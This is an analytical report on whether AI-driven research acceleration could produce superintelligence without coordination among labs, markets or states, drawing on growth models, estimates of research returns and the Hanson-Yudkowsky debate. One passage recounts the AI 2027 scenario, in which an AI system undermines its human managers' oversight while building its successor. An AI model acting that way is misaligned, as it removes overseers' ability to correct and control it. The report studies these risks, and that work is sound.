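# Does an AI-accelerated path to superintelligence require human coordination?

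## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that outperforms large organisations of people across nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one. The frontier laboratories, meaning the companies that train the most capable AI models, now use those models to do part of the research that leads to better models, and some researchers think this process could lead to superintelligence. This report asks whether it could do so if the people involved follow no common plan. Unlike the Apollo programme, which had one funder and one goal, AI development involves many firms, several governments and a chip industry, each with its own aims.

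Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it called that figure uncertain, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. People still run the process. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that number comes from interviews and informal polls. The gap between that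 estimate and the 1.9-fold measured gain suggests that staff overrate the help, or that something other than their output limits the pace.

There is no common plan for this work. OpenAI, a rival, aims to have its own automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

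### AGI, superintelligence and the routes between them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets the threshold at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because current models are. Those models lack breadth and reliability. In November 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested six of them, including the two that lead its own capability index, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This result is evidence against the claim that AGI already exists, though one employer's standard cannot settle the question.

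Many writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he describes three forms it might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

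Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with organisations instead of individual minds. Their definition requires a system to beat large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a thought experiment, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably do better, and in a tenth of the time or less. An engineer's mind running a thousand times faster would arguably be one of Bostrom's speed superintelligences, but it would fail this test unless it could also outdo a large corporation or a whole research field. The test does not restrict how the system achieves the result, and Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies of one model. This definition suits a question about coordination because a large organisation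 is itself a group of people who have learned to coordinate.

They describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could run side by side:

1. Developers scale up what already works, with more compute, larger models and more data.
2. Researchers find a new paradigm, such as a different architecture or way of training, that removes limits of the present one.
3. Many AGI systems work together, by design or through market dealings, and become superintelligent as a group.
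4. AI systems improve the research that produces AI, and each generation speeds up work on the next.

Pathways to superintelligence differ in the human coordination they require. Scaling depends on enormous contributions from chip makers, power companies and investors. A new paradigm might come from one small team, and nobody can plan when that will happen.

### What counts as coordination

People can fit their work together at five levels, and the phrase "without unified coordination" excludes fewer of them than it may seem to.

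| Level | What fits the work together | Possible without unified coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one organisation | Managers, a shared budget, common tools | Yes |
| Through markets | Prices, contracts, technical standards | Yes |
| Among rival firms | Agreements between competitors, for instance on safety tests or pace | Yes, unless all the leading rivals join |
| By a state | One national plan or authority that the main developers follow | No |
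| Worldwide | One plan or authority that the main developers in all countries follow | No |

Unified coordination means that the main actors follow one agreed plan or one authority, whether national or global. Coordination within a single laboratory falls far short of that, however tight it is. According to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) doing research and engineering work in August 2026. Coordinating them with each other and with the staff is a large task, but it all happens inside one firm.

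Markets let many more actors fit their work together without a common plan, through prices, contracts and standards. This is decentralised coordination. A laboratory, for example, buys chips from a company whose plans it does not control, and that company buys from others. An uncoordinated path can also include government, since a state that enforces contracts or grants a permit for a power line has not put the developers under one plan. AI's dependence on thousands of suppliers therefore does not rule out an uncoordinated path. It would do so only if those suppliers, or the laboratories they serve, could not do their part unless somebody directed them all.

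### Getting there, sooner, and safely

The title combines three questions: what coordination people need to reach superintelligence at all, to reach it sooner, and to reach it safely. An answer to one can be useless for the others, because coordination can speed up development or slow it down. Rivals might reach superintelligence earlier if they pooled their chips and researchers. If they agreed to limit the pace of development, they would reach it later, but perhaps more safely.

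In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development across several laboratories and countries, arguing that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). That argument is about safety, and it assumes that development will continue without an agreement. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly want governments to prepare tools for checking compliance with future agreements on pace, because competition pushes each developer to race ahead. Such proposals don't show that superintelligence is out of reach without a treaty, because they address a different question.

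A second distinction concerns the conditions on which a path depends. Some of them drive progress: chips, electricity, data, money, good ideas. Others only have to hold so that nobody stops it. Governments must permit the work, the public must put up with it, and rivals must not sabotage it. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, and six are of the driving sort:

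- too little good data
- resource demands that grow too fast
- limits of neural networks
- research that gets harder
- an inability to form new concepts
- the difficulty of grading work that exceeds human ability

Only deliberate slowdown, through regulation or public backlash, belongs with the conditions for not being stopped.

A lack of chips can be either a shortage of a driving input or the result of someone stopping a laboratory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* names the pace of chip fabrication and of grid expansion as possible limits on progress, and those are shortages of a driving input. But a government that forbids the sale of chips to a laboratory is stopping it. The absence of coordination can also either help or hinder progress. It makes a joint halt harder to arrange, which favours continued progress. But Chan and colleagues warn that a state might threaten or take pre-emptive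 action if it sees a rival about to gain a decisive military lead, and a general agreement is one of the few things that could remove that motive.

Institutional capacity, the ability of firms and governments to adopt, check, permit and govern a new technology, matters for both kinds of condition. A slow permit office can delay a power station without anyone deciding to slow AI down.

### Compute, efficiency and the research loop

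Compute is processing capacity, and a laboratory uses it in three ways. Training compute builds a model. Experimental compute tests ideas, often on smaller models, to see which to use in the next large one. Inference compute runs finished models, both for customers and, increasingly, to do research inside the company. All three can use the same chips, so a laboratory that runs more copies of its model to come up with ideas has fewer chips left to test them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat each of the three as a separate possible bottleneck.

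Better methods let developers get more capability from the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Genewein and colleagues use a round figure of three per year and cite an estimate of about six for recent models. These estimates vary widely because they depend on which capability one tries to match.

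Recursive self-improvement has no settled meaning, so two experts can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it is under way. In the broad sense, it means that AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The process has begun in the broad sense, but Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had not begun in the strict sense, and METR's November findings showed that people were still in charge.

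Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. This is a much stronger condition than AI helping with research. An assistant that makes every researcher twice as fast speeds up progress once, and the pace need not rise again unless the assistant keeps improving enough. A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration caused by better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a laboratory can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

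### Good's argument and the gap in it

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 considered an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Ord points out that Good left one step implicit: the first machine creates a second, the second a third, and so on.

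Even if we grant the repetition, the conclusion does not follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each generation of machine does research twice as fast as the one before, but each new design takes four times as much research. Then every step takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down although every machine does design a better one. Now suppose each design takes only one and a half times as much research. Every step then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and if the first takes a year, an endless series of steps fits into four years, which in theory is an explosion. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions in any finite system would typically make such growth level off far earlier.

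Good's premise holds in both cases, but they differ in how fast the difficulty rises compared with the ability to deal with it. Economists express this comparison in a growth equation. The outcome depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent.

The history of other technologies gives some reason to expect that AI research will get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they also point out that if a laboratory's computing power, counting gains in efficiency, grows tenfold a year, it could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year, at the same cost. Those researchers could do the extra thinking, but they would still have to run experiments and wait for the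 results, and Chan and colleagues note that a single large training run can take three months or more.

### Five views

Some researchers think that one laboratory with enough chips could automate its own research and reach superintelligence without agreement from outsiders. Others expect superintelligence to come from many firms and specialised AI systems that trade with one another without a common plan. Advocates of a state-led or joint project believe that it will require more money, power, chips and security than private companies can arrange. Those who worry most about safety want rivals to reach an agreement because they accept that superintelligence could arrive without a common plan. A last group expects firms, regulators and the public to set the pace, because a capability in a laboratory changes little until institutions learn to use, check and permit it.

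## The view that one laboratory could do it alone

On this view, a company that already has a large stock of chips and a model good enough to do AI research could reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, with all the necessary coordination taking place inside the firm. The view can be right even if the company does not make its own chips or generate its own electricity.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

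In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) put the argument in economic terms by asking what return an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He illustrated the possible answers with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

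Yudkowsky used k to label three possible outcomes, without claiming that AI research behaves like uranium. If k is below 1, millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than a single one would, because the easy discoveries are gone. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up growth that the whole economy drives. If k is far above 1, a single system can improve itself quickly by rewriting its own software or getting more hardware, before anyone has to build a chip factory.

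He favoured the last of these. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but never in larger or faster brains, and an AI could reinvest its gains in the equivalent. He also argued that evolution did not need exponentially more effort to get from earlier hominids to modern humans. That is indirect evidence at best, since improvements that came easily through evolution may be hard for engineers to make.

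Yudkowsky argued that one project could pull far ahead if there were few leading projects, they published little, and their designs differed too much for them to use each other's improvements. A lead of seven days might then become too large to close. But he admitted that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, and that this had moved him some way towards the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who expects improvements to spread among many projects. The leading models of 2026 are also much more alike than the AI designs of 2013, so a rival could use a leaked idea more easily.

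Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, he says a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). After a point he calls crossover, the system supplies most of that effort itself, so optimisation power rises with its ability. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall too, and concluded that the step from human level to superintelligence would more likely take somewhere between minutes and years than decades.

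The guide's author doubts that crossover would come so soon. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches. They save 0.05 per cent of that time, which barely speeds up the next improvement. The feedback is strong only if an improvement speeds up most of the work that leads to the next one. Full automation of AI research would meet that condition, but a good coding assistant might not.

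One of Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance is that a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet. A reader objected in a comment below the guide that such a system would probably have read most of it on the way to human level. The objection has since proved right, because language models learned from much of the web long before they matched people. The case therefore depends on how much research can still improve AI once developers have used up such one-off gains.

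### When AI research speeds itself up

A growth equation makes Bostrom's ratio precise. Let A be the level of software, measured so that a doubling of A is worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let L be the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ is an elasticity: one per cent more labour speeds up progress by λ per cent. It is below 1 if researchers who work side by side duplicate effort or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, g:

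g = L^λ / A^β

The top of the fraction, L^λ, corresponds to optimisation power, and the bottom, A^β, to recalcitrance. As long as people do the research, L does not depend on A. Progress at a laboratory with a constant staff therefore slows down, because A^β keeps rising while L^λ stays the same.

Once AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

g = A^(λ−β)

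Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. With the same β and λ = 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent more time than the last. The two examples differ only in λ, which reflects how well many researchers combine their work. On these made-up numbers, coordination inside the firm determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

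If the first doubling takes a month in both examples, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about seven and a half months in the first and fourteen in the second, where r is lower. When r is close to 1, how fast the process starts can therefore matter more early on than whether r is slightly above or below that threshold.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the work. If the research workforce and the level of software both grow at steady rates, L^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles.

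Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The best data come from computer vision. Epoch AI compared the number of researchers in that field with the fall in the compute needed to train a system to a given standard, and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson thought that r for AI software as a whole might be between 1 and 4, since these figures leave out many gains in capability. But all the estimates come from years when researchers' compute was also growing, so Eth and Davidson lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory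 with a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the same figure for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models further after the main training | 4 |
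| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Much of this is judgement. In the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden multiply by 2, a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would have given a final r of about 1.0, right at the threshold, while using 2.5 would have given about 1.5.

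They allow for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and conclude that there is about a 60 per cent chance that progress will accelerate at first. That figure follows almost directly from the range, because 58 per cent of their distribution lies above 1, so it reflects how unsure they are rather than a measurement.

Later work has not settled the question. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models with ranges that include values above and below 1, and describes the data on research effort and its results as very imperfect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes whose benefits grow with training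 compute. If so, past figures would overstate what a laboratory could achieve without new chips. But Epoch AI also considers some of the estimates in earlier analyses too conservative, so the error could be in either direction.

### How much progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values drawn from their ranges. They forecast a probability of about 60 per cent that AI would make more than three years of progress in under one year, and about 20 per cent for more than ten years. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of growing compute, although in the model all the progress comes from software. The forecast depends on several assumptions:

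- AI already does all the research. It replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast.
- The laboratory gets no more compute from then on.
- Nobody stops the work to understand the results, check their safety or assess legal risks.
- Software has accounted for half of recent AI progress, and further gains in efficiency will raise capability as much as they have so far.
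- Extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of compute for experiments.

Fixed compute makes the forecast cautious, since a real company would probably keep buying chips. The absence of pauses does the opposite.

The 60 per cent figure depends less on acceleration than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. Because software accounts for half of all progress, this would produce four years of overall progress in one year, even if the pace never rose again. The evidence for this initial jump is thin. Five researchers' answers imply a speed-up of 10 or 28 times, depending on how the interviewer put the question, and an economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some easy improvements.

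Acceleration also ends well before software reaches its limits. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, so most of the improvement comes while progress is slowing. To estimate the whole distance, Davidson and Houlden compared the perhaps 10^28 calculations needed to train a future AI with the about 10^24 that a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They then added guesses about how far the brain itself falls short of the ideal. They arrived at 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, which they call a massive uncertainty. They also cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that an explosion driven by software alone would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

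Making three years' worth of progress in one year also might not produce a superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that it would take about six years' worth of progress from their starting point to reach an AI researcher that exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the typical researcher at a leading company. A laboratory that made three years' worth of progress in one year would get about halfway to that level.

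The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is faster. In it, AI systems automate AI research in early 2027 and superintelligence arrives at the end of that year. Scott Alexander, one of its writers, defends this pace in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He concedes that extra researchers help less when compute stays the same. But he argues that AI researchers can also think faster, and that most of the human researchers the team surveyed said AI help would speed up their work somewhat even without more compute. Alexander expects these modest gains to compound into a takeoff of about a year, too fast for factory construction or regulation to delay it.

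Davidson and Houlden put the probability of a faster pace than the one in *AI 2027* at about 20 per cent, so one can accept their model and still think the scenario unlikely. They also expect a slower transition than Bostrom did, who thought that days or weeks were plausible. The scenario also depends on a step that had not happened by November 2026, when METR found that people still directed the research at Anthropic.

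### What the laboratory would still need

A laboratory working alone would need enough chips at the outset. Eth and Davidson point out that a company can run copies of a model on the chips it used to train that model. In 2025, the chips used to train one leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But if an AI needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

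Management has to keep up with the number of researchers. For a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, Davidson and Houlden's starting point would be 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents at work in August 2026, but it did not claim that each could replace an average researcher. Poor management means a low λ in the growth equation. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about one and a half times as fast, but they admit they know of no good evidence for the figure. In their model, compute for experiments also has half the weight in research, which halves the effect of additional labour. With an r of 1.2, each doubling would then take only about 3 per cent less time than the last, instead of 7 per cent.

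The company would also have to be able to trust the AIs doing its research. In *AI 2027*, the leading laboratory turns into a corporation of AIs under a shrinking number of human managers, and one of its systems begins to undermine their oversight while it prepares its successor. The laboratory is skilled and fast enough to reach superintelligence, but its managers lose control of what they are building. This weakens the claim that one firm could build superintelligence safely more than the claim that it could build it at all.

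A laboratory needs secrecy mainly to keep its lead. It would still advance if rivals copied every improvement, but they would advance with it. To be the only one to reach superintelligence, it has to protect its methods and finished models from theft. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an archived blog post, notes that self-improvement might be hard to detect early on because it might need few outside inputs. It adds that this could put one project in control of everything only if self-improvement were the fastest route to progress. A company that could learn more by trading ideas with others would progress more slowly if it kept to itself.

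The company also has to pay for electricity, staff and repairs for as long as the work lasts, and chips that do research cannot serve paying customers at the same time. It might be able to fund a one-year takeoff from savings or credit, but a five-year takeoff would probably require new investors, who would want to know what they were funding.

Finally, outsiders would have to leave the laboratory alone. Eth and Davidson describe what would happen "by default", if companies pursue their own short-term interests and society does not slow them down. They don't recommend this course, and suggest, for instance, that companies commit not to let AI speed up software progress beyond some limit, such as five times the recent pace, without strict precautions. Even in *AI 2027*, outsiders don't leave the laboratory alone for long. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the American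 government realizes what is happening in early 2027, and in one version of the ending it makes a deal with a Chinese superintelligence that has less compute, but only after both sides have a superintelligence.

### The world economy behind the laboratory

An obvious objection is that no laboratory works alone. A laboratory gets its chips from a global supply chain, its electricity from a grid it does not run, and its money from customers and investors. It would have to stop its research if it lost any of these.

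Defenders of this view reply that most of this work is finished before the process begins. A chip in a data centre keeps running whether or not its maker delivers another one. Yudkowsky's fast scenario leaves out new chip factories for this reason, and Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant to find out how far software could get without new chips. The laboratory would depend on what the world economy had already produced, and its chips would only have to last until it had a superintelligence.

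The reply is sound for chips if the process is fast. Eth and Davidson work through a slow case with an r of 0.7, in which the first doubling of software takes a month and each later one takes 35 per cent longer. The laboratory would still improve its software about thirtyfold in a little under a year. But the fifth doubling would take 100 days, and if the pattern continued, the tenth would take more than a year. By then rivals could have installed newer chips, and the laboratory would probably want to buy some too. With a low r, the laboratory could still reach superintelligence, but it would rely on its suppliers, investors and government for longer.

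The reply does not work for electricity, because a data centre cannot store a year's supply and needs the power company to deliver it every day. But an ordinary contract is enough for that, so the objection shows only that the laboratory needs decentralised coordination.

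## The view that markets would supply the coordination

A laboratory that buys its electricity and chips is already part of a market. Some researchers think the market also produces most of the progress in AI. In their view, many firms each improve some part of AI, sell the result or see others copy it, and buy what they do not make. Decentralised coordination would then be enough to produce superintelligence, which could arrive without any one team getting far ahead.

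Robin Hanson made this case in a debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008 on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities. Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-written AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 per cent.

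### Many small innovations

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw sooner than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools. He led a skilled team with that aim for years, and in the 1960s they built the first computer mouse and an early form of hypertext. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders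 and users. Yudkowsky replied that the project was not recursive enough, because the tools helped people but did not improve the brains that still did the thinking.

Hanson also looked at the three events that he thinks sharply raised the world's growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. When farming spread, about half of the change came from farmers taking land and half from neighbours copying or intermarrying with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early, but it needed the rest of northern Europe to trade with. The gains spread to more people each time, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more easily. Three events are a small sample, and he calls them a useful but weak guide.

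Robin Hanson has more evidence on the size of innovations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that progress is rarely "lumpy" because most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. Recent work on AI partly supports this. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes, though Epoch AI suspects that a few changes account for much of the measured gain.

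Hanson's conclusion can hold even if some innovations are big, as long as they spread. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a large step, but Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Because the design was public, it could not put one team far ahead of the rest of the world.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's case for a single leading project depended on AI designs being too different to share improvements. He argued that if two programs with different designs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and neither can simply copy the other's. Programmers in 2008 shared data and code libraries, but almost never what a program had learned. The compounding gains from an AI's self-improvement would therefore stay with that AI.

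He also doubted that specialised AIs could together do everything a person can without any one of them being able to do it alone. He compared the idea to an economy that makes only toasters. Making a toaster takes so many other industries that an economy able to do it could also make dishwashers. Likewise, an AI that could do original biology research would need general abilities that let it learn many other jobs.

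Hanson answered that new technologies nearly always start in many forms and then converge, as people find out what works and settle on standards. Developers who stick to odd designs fall behind those who can share improvements.

Both men were partly right. Designs did converge, as Hanson expected, but the leading models of 2026 are general systems, and nobody assembles them from modules bought on a market. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, but language models trained on ordinary text went much further. That text does contain much of what people have learned, though, which Hanson had said any AI would have to inherit. Yudkowsky's picture of a small team working in a basement with a few deep insights has been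 no more accurate, since the frontier laboratories employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars on chips.

Yudkowsky argued that even if Hanson were right about trade, AIs might exchange improvements and advance together, but people could not install those improvements in their own brains. He compared humanity to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. In that case, a market might produce superintelligence without a planner and still leave people with nothing to sell.

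### Services, gradual takeoff and civilisation

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, added a more detailed account of the technology to the market view. Hanson had criticised him in 1999 for imagining factories that needed almost nothing from the rest of the economy. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an AI economy made of services. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stops. AI research also consists of such tasks, including proposing designs, preparing data, running the training and testing the result. Once AI services do all of this, they speed up the development of further services, although no system rewrites itself or has a long-term goal of its own. Drexler calls the services comprehensive because they include the service of developing new ones.

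A single company could offer all these services, so Drexler's argument shows that a decentralised path is possible but not that it is likely. Buyers may also prefer one system that does a whole job to twenty services they have to combine. Anthropic's 30,000 agents fall between the two, since they divide the work into tasks but one company runs them all.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) how suddenly the change would come. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in history. He reasoned that before anyone built an AI excellent at research, somebody would build a slightly worse one, and companies would use it because it made money. The excellent AI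 would then enter an economy already full of systems nearly as good.

The usual counterexample is that people have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so a small change could bring a large gain. AI companies select for useful abilities at every stage, so they should have fewer such gains left to find.

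His argument is weaker when the last part of a job to be automated limits the speed of the whole. If people still do a twentieth of the research at their old speed, research overall can go at most 20 times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Automating that last twentieth could remove the limit at once, and a small improvement in AI would then produce a large jump in output. A gradual takeoff could also be unequal, because the same company could lead throughout.

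François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, went further in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), arguing that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that a person who grew up without them would achieve very little. No individual has designed a mind better than their own, but civilisation improves itself because each generation uses the last one's tools to make better ones. Chollet expected AI to be one more such tool. He added that scientific progress had stayed roughly steady while the resources devoted to science grew enormously, because each advance made the next one harder.

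This is a good argument against a lone mind that improves itself. It is weaker against a laboratory with many AI researchers, because they could divide up the work, build tools for one another and draw on much of what people have written. Such a laboratory might be a small civilisation in Chollet's sense. It would still depend on others for factories, customers and most of the instruments people use to test ideas against the physical world.

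### Better chips and more chips

The need for outsiders grows if better software alone is not enough. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further feedback loops through the chip industry. In the first, AI designs better chips, which run better AI. In the second, AI and robots build more chip factories, whose chips run more and better AI. The table gives the paper's estimates. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML is a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines.

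| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | All labour for building and running chip factories |
| Main delays | Months to fit new technology into factories, and many months to make the chips | Years to build new factories |
| Industries | Chip design, manufacturing and equipment | The same, plus mining, transport, construction and energy |
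| Who could run it | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, with indirect power for chip-industry firms | Those owners and firms, together with much of the industrial base |
| Countries likely to take part | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | The same, plus China, the Gulf states and many others |
| Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | About 65% | About 80% |
| Room for growth in effective compute | About a millionfold | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

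Effective compute is processing capacity adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. The two percentages give the chance that r is above 1 in each loop. In the past, each doubling of all inputs to hardware research led to about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer doublings from AI, though still more than one, because AI would at first increase only the thinking that goes into research. Chip production starts closer to the threshold of 1. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which puts r at 1, and any improvement in their design raises it above 1. Scarce minerals could lower r, although innovation has so far more than made up for shortages of raw materials.

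Delays in chip technology vary. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks. Replacing the existing stock of chips takes longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so making as many chips as the company has ever sold would take roughly a year. A better machine from ASML takes longer still, because ASML has to build it and the chip maker has to install it.

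Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because the laboratories know their own work and can generate the data to automate it. Chip engineers don't work at AI laboratories, and they often pass on specialised knowledge from master to apprentice. Their experiments also take place in the physical world, which makes it harder to give an AI quick feedback. A laboratory that wants to automate chip research therefore needs expertise that other firms have, and would probably have to buy it or form a partnership.

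How much this matters depends on the software loop. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, improvements in software and chip design are together too weak to sustain acceleration. Progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as robots expand industry. In another, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls until chips catch up. Both scenarios fit the market view, because strongly superhuman AI arrives only after a long industrial expansion. The single-laboratory case fits better with a third scenario, in which software improves at least a millionfold within months and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in the other two loops.

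These percentages all leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation and conflict. That is why the figure for chip production is higher than the one for software, even though chip production involves far more people who could refuse to take part.

### One chip without a planner

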